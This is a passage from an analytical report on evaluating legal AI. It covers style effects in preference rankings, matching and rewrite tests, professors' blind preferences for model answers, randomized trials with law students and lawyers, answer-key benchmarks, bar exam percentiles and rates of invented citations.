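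The association was also weaker in longer conversations. Under the full adjustment, it was 15.8 per cent when people voted after one question and 3.1 per cent when they voted after several. People who have seen a model handle follow-up questions can judge it on more than the layout of its answers. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### What the adjustment can get wrong

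Style control treats γ as a measure of raters' preference for style, but γ may instead reflect a preference for content that takes up space. Imagine raters who care only about how many legal issues an answer handles correctly. Each additional issue takes about 100 words and raises the odds of winning by half. If the evaluator measures words but not issues, the regression will attribute this increase to the extra words, giving a γ of ln(1.5), or about 0.4, per 100 words. A model that typically covers one more issue than its rival then loses 0.4 in the adjustment. Its win rate falls from 65 to 55 per cent, as in the earlier example, even though no rater cared about length.

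No one could detect the mistake from the votes alone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In the French data, models that used more formatting also tended to have higher ratings, which fits either explanation.

One partial check is whether adjusted rankings agree better with tests that have answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such measures and found no sign that they do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, covered 38 of their models. Its rank correlation with the French ranking was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison lacks several of the models that moved furthest. Most of the seven measures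 also test mathematics, science or coding, so they are of little use for judging advice on a search. Still, these figures don't support the claim that the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right because the gap between them at least shows how sensitive a model's position is to presentation.

The opposite error is to remove too little of style's effect. The adjustment covers only the features in x, so the effect of any other feature of presentation stays in β and is counted as strength. If A's confident tone is worth a further 0.2 on the same scale, A's real lead over B is 0.02, and its win rate on substance would be about 50.5 per cent rather than 55. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the Chatbot Arena method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds, but more features could always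 be added.

The way an answer appears on screen can also affect votes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied this using random assignment on the French site. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the software randomly chose whether to generate a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or to display the stored one all at once. Many texts appeared both ways. Averaged over 265 of them, the same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. A regression on words, headings and bold text could not detect this effect, because none of them had changed.

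In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. They adjusted the scores for the job, the candidate and each grader's strictness. Measured features of the text then explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did (0.910 against 0.911). But those features included how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and the candidate's CV, which is largely a matter of content. An evaluator who adjusted for all of them would risk removing the differences in quality that the test was meant to measure.

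### Matching answers on length and layout

A simpler method is to compare only answers that look alike. The evaluator counts votes only on pairs that meet set criteria, such as a length difference of at most 15 per cent and the same number of headings. This avoids assuming a formula for how length affects votes.

Comparing only answers of similar length discards a lot of data. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a 15 per cent limit on length to 1,625 pairs of answers and kept 310. With 310 votes, a win rate of 55 per cent is within the usual margin of error around 50 per cent. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. If model A usually writes 600 words and model B usually writes 200, the pairs of similar length contain A's shortest answers and B's longest, which may be answers to unusual questions. The evaluator can avoid these problems by asking both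 models for 300 words of plain text, but that tests how well they write to a limit, and a hard legal question may need more room.

Matching on length also leaves every other difference in place, as Yang and colleagues found when they audited a set of human preferences. Annotators had watched short videos and chosen the better of two descriptions of the emotions in them. Developers then trained graders to predict those choices, assuming that a grader has to understand the video to do so. Yang and colleagues tested that assumption with a simple regression that received only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it.

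The probe had a weighted F1 score of 65.8. A trained grader that received the text, pictures and sound scored 66.8, and the margins of error overlapped. Weighted F1 resembles macro-F1, except that common categories count for more. On the 310 matched pairs, a probe given only the lengths did worse than chance, so the matching had removed length as a cue. A probe given both the lengths and the writer's name scored 64.4, against 65.3 for the grader.

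The graders could infer which model had written each description, though they were not given the names. A basic classifier identified the writer from among seven models 99.5 per cent of the time using vocabulary alone, and the models' win rates ranged from 32 to 79 per cent. Yang and colleagues then looked at the 552 pairs in which the annotator had preferred the description from the model that usually lost. Trained graders sided with the usual winner in 63 to 80 per cent of these pairs, so they agreed with the annotator less often than chance.

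The audit shows that a grader can reach these scores without checking the video. It does not show that the annotators chose by style, because a model may win often by describing emotions better, and its name would then predict their choices. The same probe would be easy to run on legal preferences. If answer length and the model's name predict lawyers' choices as well as a trained grader does, the grader's score is no evidence that it can assess legal reasoning.

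### Rewriting the style and corrupting the content

To find out whether style causes a preference, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time. The swap method does this in both directions. First the evaluator rewrites an answer in a different style and keeps its content. Then the evaluator introduces an error and keeps the style. For the perfume case this gives four versions of the answer "no": the reasoning is either sound or rests on the mistaken idea that the officer needed a warrant, and the presentation is either plain or polished. Different raters see different versions and say whether they approve of the answer. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

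| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 70% | 78% |
| Reasoning based on a warrant | 40% | 62% |

Polish adds 8 points to the sound answer and 22 to the flawed one, so the gap between sound and flawed reasoning, which the evaluator wants raters to notice, shrinks from 30 points to 16. Style control with a single γ would miss most of this narrowing, because it treats style as adding the same amount on the log-odds scale whatever the content.

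Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, used this method to test models as graders, on questions that included a set from professional law exams. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a short correct explanation and a version with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed inference, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. They made a polished version of each pair, and another in which the flawed answer was about twice as long. A grader passed only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the change. On a subset of difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 89.7 per cent, but it scored only 59.2 per cent on missing qualifications, which is a concern in law because leaving out an "unless" can reverse the advice.

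The paper also explains why evaluators should make the changes before anyone votes. If an evaluator rewrites two answers in the same style after people have chosen between them, the choice may no longer hold, because the old style may have influenced it.

Rewriting can itself make an answer better or worse, so a careful test includes a harmless rewrite as a control. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests graders of research proposals, calls this a sham edit and subtracts its effect:

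adjusted preference = P(original wins against corrupted copy) − P(original wins against sham copy)

If a grader prefers the original to the corrupted copy 80 per cent of the time, and to the harmless rewrite 55 per cent of the time, only the difference of 25 percentage points reflects the error. In the paper's check, the grader rated the original and the harmless rewrite as tied in every comparison, so there was nothing to subtract.

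It is difficult to make sure that a rewrite has kept the content. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, uses automatic checks, such as requiring a rewrite to share enough of its words with the original and, in mathematics and code, to keep every number. Such checks are too weak for law, where changing "lawful" to "unlawful" alters one word of a hundred-word answer and reverses its conclusion, so a lawyer needs to read both versions. Sometimes nobody can separate style from content. "The search was probably unlawful" sounds less confident than "the search was unlawful", but it also makes a different claim, which may be more accurate in a hard case.

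### Scoring correctness separately

The last remedy is to stop asking which answer is better overall. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers, and the raters scored those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can't see that trade-off in an overall score. *Style Outweighs Substance* found a similar problem with model graders, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of the models being graded.

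Adding a second question to the ballot is not enough. The voters in the study by Chen and colleagues could say whether an answer was incorrect, and the way it appeared on screen still affected what they said. The scoring of correctness needs its own procedure. For the perfume case, the evaluator could write down four points before seeing any model's answer:

- Courts must exclude the perfume if the search was unlawful.
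- The test is whether the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion, not whether he had a warrant.
- The guard's remark is the only ground he had.
- Without the perfume, nothing proves a theft.

The evaluator then removes headings and bold type from the answers and gives the plain text to lawyers, who mark each point as right, wrong or missing. Other people rate the original versions for clarity. The evaluator reports the two scores separately.

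A long answer has more chances to hit the right points, even though length itself earns no credit here. An answer that makes ten statements about the search might include all four correct points and six false ones. The lawyers should therefore count false statements too. This answer would then score four out of four for coverage, but only 40 per cent of its statements would be right. Length and tone could still influence a tired marker, but less so when the marker is checking whether an answer applies the reasonable-grounds test than when choosing the better of two answers.

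Lawyers may still disagree about whether the guard's remark was enough to justify the search. The evaluator can require the answer to address this issue and state the facts on each side accurately, without requiring a particular conclusion.

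## Do lawyers prefer model answers because they are more correct?

Lawyers can recognise bad law, so length and layout should sway them less than they sway the general public. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had sixteen contracts professors choose between answers by language models and by other professors, without telling them which was which. The professors chose the model's answer about three times in four. The models' answers may have been more correct, but the professors had written theirs in a few minutes, and a teacher may prefer the fuller of two correct answers.

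### Sixteen contracts professors

The professors taught at fourteen American law schools and used the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class. The researchers selected 40, ten from each of four categories: what a case or statute says, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to invented facts, and the policy behind a rule. One question was whether an offer expires when the other party makes a counteroffer, and another was why contract law disfavours punitive damages. The professors who submitted the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer.

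Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. They had instructions to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research if they could. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model when the experiment took place in August 2025. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model but could also consult the casebook.

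The researchers told both systems to answer as a contracts professor would in office hours, without bullet points, in 50 to 108 words and ideally about 90. They allowed up to 155 words if a question needed it. They took these limits from sample answers that the professors had supplied with their questions. Half of those answers were between 50 and 108 words long. The researchers also standardised the typography of all the answers. In Stanford Law School's interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, co-author Julian Nyarko adds that they deleted any opening in which a model described itself as a language model.

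The professors then acted as judges. On a website, they saw a question with two answers side by side, in random order, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. Their instructions were to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgement. They could also flag one or both answers as harmful to student learning.

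The judges made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two Google systems. On average, the models won 75.33 per cent of their contests with professors. Each of the sixteen judges preferred the models' answers in at least 56 per cent of these contests. The professors' own results varied far more, with one winning 51 per cent of contests against the models and another winning 3 per cent. Judges flagged 3.53 per cent of the models' answers as harmful, and 12.06 per cent of the professors'.

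If the models won because they recalled the law more accurately, their lead should be larger on questions about what a case or statute says than on questions with no fixed answer. But Gemini won 77 per cent of contests on cases and statutes, only slightly more than the 74 per cent it won on hypotheticals. NotebookLM also gained little from having the casebook. It won only 40 per cent of its contests with Gemini, and 42 per cent when the casebook contained the answer. Gemini may already have learned the material in training, or the judges may have given little weight to how closely an answer followed the text.

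### How much the textual features explained

The length limits matched the two groups only roughly. A quarter of the professors' sample answers were shorter than 50 words, which was the minimum for the models, and their target was 90. A professor's correct 40-word answer was therefore likely to be compared with a model answer about twice as long.

To find out how much such differences mattered, Salinas and colleagues tried to predict the judges' choices from the text alone. They measured seven features of each answer, including its length, its readability, how confident it sounded and how often it referred to legal authorities, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers in each pair. Length was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other, on a logarithmic scale, had 89 per cent higher odds of being chosen, so it would be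 chosen 65 per cent of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Answers with shorter words and sentences did worse, as did those with more questions and prompts for the student. A confident tone had no detectable effect.

The researchers used this regression to predict how often the models would win. They sorted the contests between models and professors into ten groups, from the lowest predicted win rate to the highest, and compared the predicted and actual win rates in each group. The models consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted win rate. The paper plots these gaps but doesn't give a single figure for how much of the models' lead the features explain. Nyarko called the unexplained part "sizable".

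The regression may even overstate the effect of the features. Style control, described in the previous section, estimates each competitor's strength and the effect of style together, but this regression had no term for who wrote the answer. If model answers were usually longer and also better for some other reason, the regression would attribute part of that reason's effect to length.

The remaining lead is still not a measure of correctness, because it includes the effect of every quality that the seven features missed, such as how smoothly an answer reads or how well chosen its examples are. Length may also have reflected content, since Nyarko thought the models' answers were often more complete, covering exceptions and edge cases, while the professors went straight to the point.

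### Did the professors share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than they had to, given their preference for model answers. For each pair of answers, the researchers compared the judges' agreement with a lower bound of |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the model's answer.

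This comparison is weaker than it looks, because agreement can never fall below that bound. Suppose many judges choose without reading, each picking the model's answer with a probability of 76 per cent. Two of them will agree 64 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²), although the bound is only 52 per cent. In contests involving Gemini, agreement was about 77 per cent on policy questions, 68 per cent on cases and statutes, and 65 per cent in the other two categories. Only the policy figure is far above the 64 per cent expected from judges with the same bias and no common standard.

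The judges' ratings of one another's answers are better evidence. Judges tended to choose a professor's answer over a model's more often when the other judges also rated that professor highly. So they shared some idea of what makes a good answer, though it could have been completeness or good prose as easily as accuracy.

### From preference to correctness

A professor can answer the counteroffer question correctly by saying that a counteroffer normally ends the original offer. An answer that also explains the exception for option contracts, in which someone has paid to keep the offer open, is correct too. Most teachers would probably hand out the second answer because it is more useful to students, but both would get full marks for accuracy.

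Models could win 75 per cent of comparisons with professors even if the two were equally accurate. Suppose that each gives a legally correct answer 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Only one answer will be correct in 18 per cent of pairs, and the model will have written it in half of those. If the judges always choose the correct answer, these pairs add only 9 percentage points to the model's win rate. The model can still reach 75 per cent by winning about 80 per cent of the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. Even if the models were correct 85 per cent of the time and the professors 95 per cent, the models could win 75 per cent overall by winning about 87 per cent of the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

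The judges also had little time to find errors. In the researchers' trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds once a judge was used to the task. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs that long just to read two 90-word answers. However, the website showed all the pairs for one question together, so judges did not have to rethink the law each time. Professors would probably notice a plain misstatement of a doctrine they teach every year, but they could easily miss a wrong detail about a case they rarely assign.

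The professors had also put limited effort into their own answers. When the researchers first asked for questions and sample answers, they suggested that the professors imagine having a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to. That is realistic for office hours, but it makes the result a comparison between models and hurried professors. Salinas and colleagues checked whether the professors did poorly because some topics were unfamiliar. They removed 14 of the 153 answers, whose writers said they did not teach the subject or had needed to look something up, and the results barely changed. The professors wrote the other 139 answers under the same time pressure, so this check cannot rule out haste as an explanation.

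The harm flag comes closer to measuring correctness, but it is not an error rate. Judges could apply its label, "Low Quality: Harms student learning", to a false statement of law, a confusing explanation or an answer too thin to help, and they would not flag an error they missed. The researchers calculated the share of judges who flagged each answer, then averaged these shares for each writer. The professors' rates ranged from 1 to almost 40 per cent, so a few professors may account for much of the difference from the models.

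Even so, the sixteen contract law professors flagged only 3.53 per cent of the models' answers, which counts against the suspicion that the answers were polished but legally wrong. They would probably have flagged more if obvious mistakes had been common. The result applies to short answers on first-year contract law, a subject that textbooks cover thoroughly. Salinas and colleagues later ranked newer models using another language model as the judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. They had validated the judge by how often it matched the professors' majority choices, so the ranking extends the finding about preference but doesn't test whether the answers are legally correct.

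### Trials that score accuracy separately

Some researchers have randomly assigned people to do legal work with or without AI and then graded the results. These trials measure the quality of the work people produce with a model's help, not the quality of the model's own answers. They are useful here because graders can score accuracy separately from writing.

Early studies found that GPT-4 improved law students' work only modestly. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students exams with and without GPT-4, then the best available model. The model helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave students realistic legal tasks and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. Students with the model worked much faster, but the quality of their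 analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI, from vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answer on them. The participants were 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota, and the six tasks included a client email, a legal memo and a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in a random arrangement (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

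Overall quality rose on four of the six tasks, by about 10 to 28 per cent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 per cent with Vincent. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) summarises the separate scores, which show where the gains came from.

| | With o1-preview | With Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mixed, but better when the task centred on one supplied document | Mixed |
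| Depth of analysis | Better on three of six tasks | Less improvement than with o1-preview |
| Clarity, organisation and professionalism | Better on several tasks | Better on several tasks |
| Invented material | 11 instances | 3 instances, about the same as without AI |

Presentation improved with both tools, but accuracy did not reliably improve with either. An overall score can rise even when the legal content is no better. For example, if organisation, clarity and professionalism each rise by 20 per cent and the other two scores stay the same, an equally weighted average of the five rises by 12 per cent.

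Better presentation is less likely to explain the deeper analysis in work done with o1-preview, because the graders scored analysis separately from clarity and organisation. But the students' work also contained more invented material when they used it. A student might use it to write a fuller argument but support one step with a case that does not exist. An answer can therefore be deeper but less reliable, and a reader who judges it by how thorough it seems may reward the invention as well as the better analysis.

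The counts of invented material are small, however. Each tool contributed to about 254 pieces of work, so 11 instances is roughly four per hundred and 3 is roughly one per hundred. If the two tools had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The raw output of such tools can contain much more invented material. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools invented material more than 17 per cent of the time. The students may have caught some inventions before handing in their work, but the two studies also used different tasks.

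### Gains that last after the tool is gone

If AI improved only the wording of answers, people who had used it should do no better when working without it later. A 2026 trial at Minnesota tested this with about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. The students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo combining five sources into a statement of one legal rule. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this step and the other had no AI. Both groups then worked without AI, first answering six multiple-choice questions and then writing a memo that applied the rule to new facts.

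The group with AI did 50 to 70 per cent better on the first memo, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and also wrote better second memos. The better second memos suggest that AI improved the legal content of the first memo as well as its style. They do not establish that the students understood the law better, because students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and a better summary of the rule gave them better notes to work from.

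In the last step, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. Some of this could be regression to the mean. Grades are partly luck, so the memos with the highest first grades tend to score lower when regraded, and those with the lowest tend to score higher. Both groups revised with AI, so the trial had no unassisted revisions for comparison.

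Results for practising lawyers are similarly mixed. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent attorneys scored their patent drafts without knowing who had AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that AI raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. A gain of 0.38 would put an average drafter ahead of about 65 per cent of colleagues without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that senior lawyers who had used AI for 90 days also showed better judgement without it. Junior lawyers did not improve on average, and their scores spread out towards both extremes. Only 91 lawyers completed the trial, so the later results could be misleading if those who left differed from those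 who stayed.

### Accuracy against the case file

The clearest gain in accuracy comes from a task that involves almost no prose. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). It assesses seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment, and highlights the passages in the file that support each recommendation.

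Three trained law students independently checked every requirement in each case, and the researchers used the majority answer as the answer key instead of the court's own decisions. Staff attorneys at the court spend about four minutes on a case, and all 188 cases in the sample had ended in a default judgment. Before the majority vote, the students agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the requirement. Agreement on whether the file supported the amount of the debt was 92 per cent, but kappa was only 0.50 because most files passed.

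In a controlled experiment with 66 other law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The largest gains came on requirements that involved a long search through the file, where errors fell by as much as 62 per cent. The one reliable improvement in accuracy with o1-preview also came on a task about a single supplied document. In both cases the user could check the model's statement against a text at hand. These are mostly questions of fact under fixed rules, so the gains may not extend to questions such as whether a guard's remark gave an officer reasonable grounds for a search.

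### Checking each legal claim

Lawyers who did not know who wrote each answer could break it into separate legal claims and check them against the casebook, the cases and the statutes. This would settle much of what the professors' preferences leave open about which answers are more correct. The professors wrote only 153 short answers, so the work would be manageable.

The checkers would need to report both the share of answers that contain an error and the number of false claims in them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which covers tools that retrieve legal sources before answering, makes this distinction. It matters when one side writes longer answers. If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, an answer with three claims is entirely correct 86 per cent of the time and one with ten claims only 60 per cent of the time. The longer answer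 would look worse on the first measure, even though its individual claims are just as reliable.

Once the errors are marked, an evaluator could re-examine the pairs in which neither answer contains an error. If the models still won about 75 per cent of these pairs, accuracy could not explain that lead. If their win rate fell to about half, accuracy would probably explain most of the overall result. The evaluator should compare pairs on the same question, because answers without errors may be concentrated on easy questions.

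Researchers would need new answers to separate the effect of completeness from that of wording. An editor could cut the extra exceptions from a model's answer until it covered the same points as the professor's, or rewrite the professor's answer in the model's style without adding any law. To test the effect of haste, the researchers could give some professors an hour and a library. They could also reverse one legal statement in a model's answer, for example by saying that a counteroffer leaves the original offer open, and count how many judges still preferred it. That would show how much a professor's preference, formed in 45 seconds, depends on whether the answer states the law correctly.

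Claim-by-claim checking is less useful for the ten policy questions. A lawyer can verify what an answer says about a case or a section of a statute, but two answers can both describe the law on punitive damages accurately and still disagree about whether it is justified.

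## What do legal tests with an answer key measure?

Checking answers claim by claim takes lawyers' time for every new model. A test with an answer key needs lawyers only once, to write the questions and the correct answers, and a program can then mark the answers of any number of models. But every question must have an answer short enough to mark automatically and certain enough to put in a key.

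### How the tests are built

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks. Legal professionals wrote some and adapted others from existing data. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers, usually yes and no. In one item, Alice agrees to sell her bike to Bob for $50, and the model must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs the contract. The prompt includes the rule that the Code covers movable goods and the common law covers real estate and services, so the model only has to recognise that a bike is movable.

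A program checks whether the model's answers match the key, then calculates balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on the questions for each correct answer. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 50 per cent, however common "yes" was in the key.

Of the 162 tasks, 119 ask the model to interpret a text, such as whether a contract clause lets one party audit the other's books. Only one task covers evidence law. Guha and colleagues also left out questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". Questions like theirs could test whether a model knows that courts exclude the perfume if the search was unlawful, but not how well it judges whether a nervous look justified the search.

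*LEXAM* (2025) draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. It has open questions, which language models grade, and multiple-choice questions built from statements that students had to mark as true or false. Each multiple-choice question presents two to five statements and four options, such as "only i and iii". One option is right, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The researchers chose the three wrong combinations at random. GPT-5 scored highest of the 26 models tested, with 62.65 per cent.

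It is hard to tell from that score how much law the model knows. A model that judged each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all five right only 59 per cent of the time. But if its combination of answers was not among the four options, it could rule that combination out and try again. The researchers therefore made another 385 questions, each with five statements, and varied the number of options from 4 to 32. Five statements have 32 possible combinations, so the longest version lists them all and the model cannot rule any out for being missing.

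*CaseLaw* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, has models read Canadian court decisions and answer questions about them, such as which case is the most relevant precedent for a given situation. Vals AI keeps the questions private and uses another language model to mark the answers. Models often went wrong by relying on their general knowledge despite instructions to use the documents. So CaseLaw partly measures careful reading, while LEXam's multiple-choice questions depend more on what the model already knows.

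### What is lost as scores bunch near the top

Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) lists 151 models as of 13 October 2026. Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. Another 50 models are within five points of the leader. The top two scores differ by the equivalent of one question in 2,000. GPT-5.2 ranks 48 places below the older GPT-5, although their scores differ by only 3.3 points.

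Errors in the answer key may account for some of the 11 points the leader lost. LegalBench seems to have no published error rate for its key, but *MMGist* (2026), a test of models that read images, cites an audit of ten major benchmarks in other fields that found wrong labels on 3.3 per cent of items on average. If 3.3 per cent of a yes-or-no key is wrong, a model that answers 92 per cent of questions correctly will score about 89 per cent. Faulty items also make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. In MMGist's data, all twelve models got the same 695 questions wrong, and a manual check found that 28 per cent of these questions were defective.

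Vals AI describes a LegalBench question with a debatable answer key. The question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, and the keyed answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered Rule 5, which covers later papers, and added that Rule 4 deals with serving a summons. Its answer was marked wrong, although Vals AI acknowledges that both rules concern notice and that the question only implies which kind is meant. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that questions with no stable best answer and errors inherited from older data are recurring problems in benchmarks. LegalBench could have both problems, since it reuses many older datasets.

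A key can also become wrong because the law changes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case from 2014 in which a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so an answer based on today's statute will be correct now but wrong for the case. When the researchers gave 13 models the current text of amended sections, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 where the rule had changed and did not fall where only the wording had changed. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of the law.

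Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores. If a test and its key are public, a model may have seen them in training and can repeat the answer without working it out. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests for this by asking a model to pick the original wording of an item in a public tax-law dataset from a set of options. After correction for any habit of choosing a particular position, such as the first option, a model that has never seen the dataset should do no better than chance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are the most likely to leak, so the hardest questions are the most informative part of an old test.

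The question can also contain the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, studied tests built from court registries, where the label might be the type of court and the text of the decision might name it, so that a model can copy the answer. One model clearly beat all the others in only two of twelve comparisons, and a different model won each. After Ovcharov masked the label names, the same model led both, and the gaps between models widened in every masked comparison. The models had seemed similar partly because they could all copy the answer.

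Keeping a test private, as Vals AI does with CaseLaw, makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the key. Vals AI has retired CaseLaw as saturated, with the top model at 79.31 per cent and the runner-up at 73.42. It does not explain why scores stopped rising so far below 100. If these scores come from the 104 questions in the test set, each has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Newer tests leave more room for improvement. The leader on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which has 262 questions written by experts, scored 75.44 per cent in late October.

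### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Developers often interpret a model's score by comparing it with people's scores, and the result depends on which people they choose. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated American bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this ranking held among candidates who sat the exam in February, who tend to score lower and many of whom had failed it the previous July.

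Compared with July candidates, the same score fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. People who passed are the most relevant comparison for someone choosing between a lawyer and a model, because people who fail cannot practise. But a percentile only shows how a model compares with lawyers at taking the exam, and Guha and colleagues point out that such exams do not always represent what people use models for.

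### Counting invented citations

Whether a cited case exists is one of the few legal questions with a nearly indisputable answer. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in two legal databases and counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or the case name did not match the reference. The share of invented citations fell from about 25 per cent for early models to 1.23 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and 74 per cent at GPT-5.1's.

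These rates are lower bounds on citation errors, because a citation to a real case can still include the wrong page number, a false quotation or a holding that the case does not contain. Dahl and colleagues had earlier tested for some of these errors by asking models questions about federal court cases, such as what a case decided. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the error rates from that research as 58 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for Llama 2. For questions about holdings, Dahl and colleagues inferred errors from contradictions between a model's answers, so they missed any mistake that the model repeated. For the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports errors on 17 to 33 per cent of queries.

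Dahl and Magesh counted faulty answers, while Liu and colleagues counted faulty citations. One answer can contain many citations, so these figures do not show a decline from 58 per cent to 6.57 per cent.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the result also depends on the database. Suppose a model invents 2 per cent of its citations and the evaluator's database contains 90 per cent of the real cases it cites. The evaluator won't find the invented cases or a tenth of the real ones, and will report that 11.8 per cent of the citations are invented. A model that cites obscure cases will look worse than one that cites famous ones. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by using Westlaw, a large commercial database, as well as a free one.

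A model can avoid inventing anything by refusing to answer, so evaluators have to count refusals separately. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 66 |
| Wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 80% | 66% |
| Errors among answers given | 20% | 6% |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but a lawyer about to file a document would probably prefer B. If the evaluator counted refusals as errors, B would have 34 errors, though it gave only four wrong answers. Counting refusals this way can greatly change a ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked second on a set of graduate science questions, with 93.18 per cent, when another model answered those it had refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th.

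Some refusals are correct. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) includes trap questions about provisions that do not exist, where the right answer is that there is no such provision. An evaluator also needs ordinary questions, because a model that always denied that a provision existed would get every trap question right.

The best current models seem to invent very little when they work from supplied documents. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives models 120 legal tasks and checks the results against the source files. Depending on its settings, GPT-6.2 Astra invented something serious enough to mislead a reader 0.03 to 0.06 times per task, or about four to seven times in the whole test. Muse Spark 1.3 did so 1.68 times per task, or about 200 times in all, yet on the grading criteria alone it would have ranked first among the top fifteen systems, with 96.0 per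 cent met.

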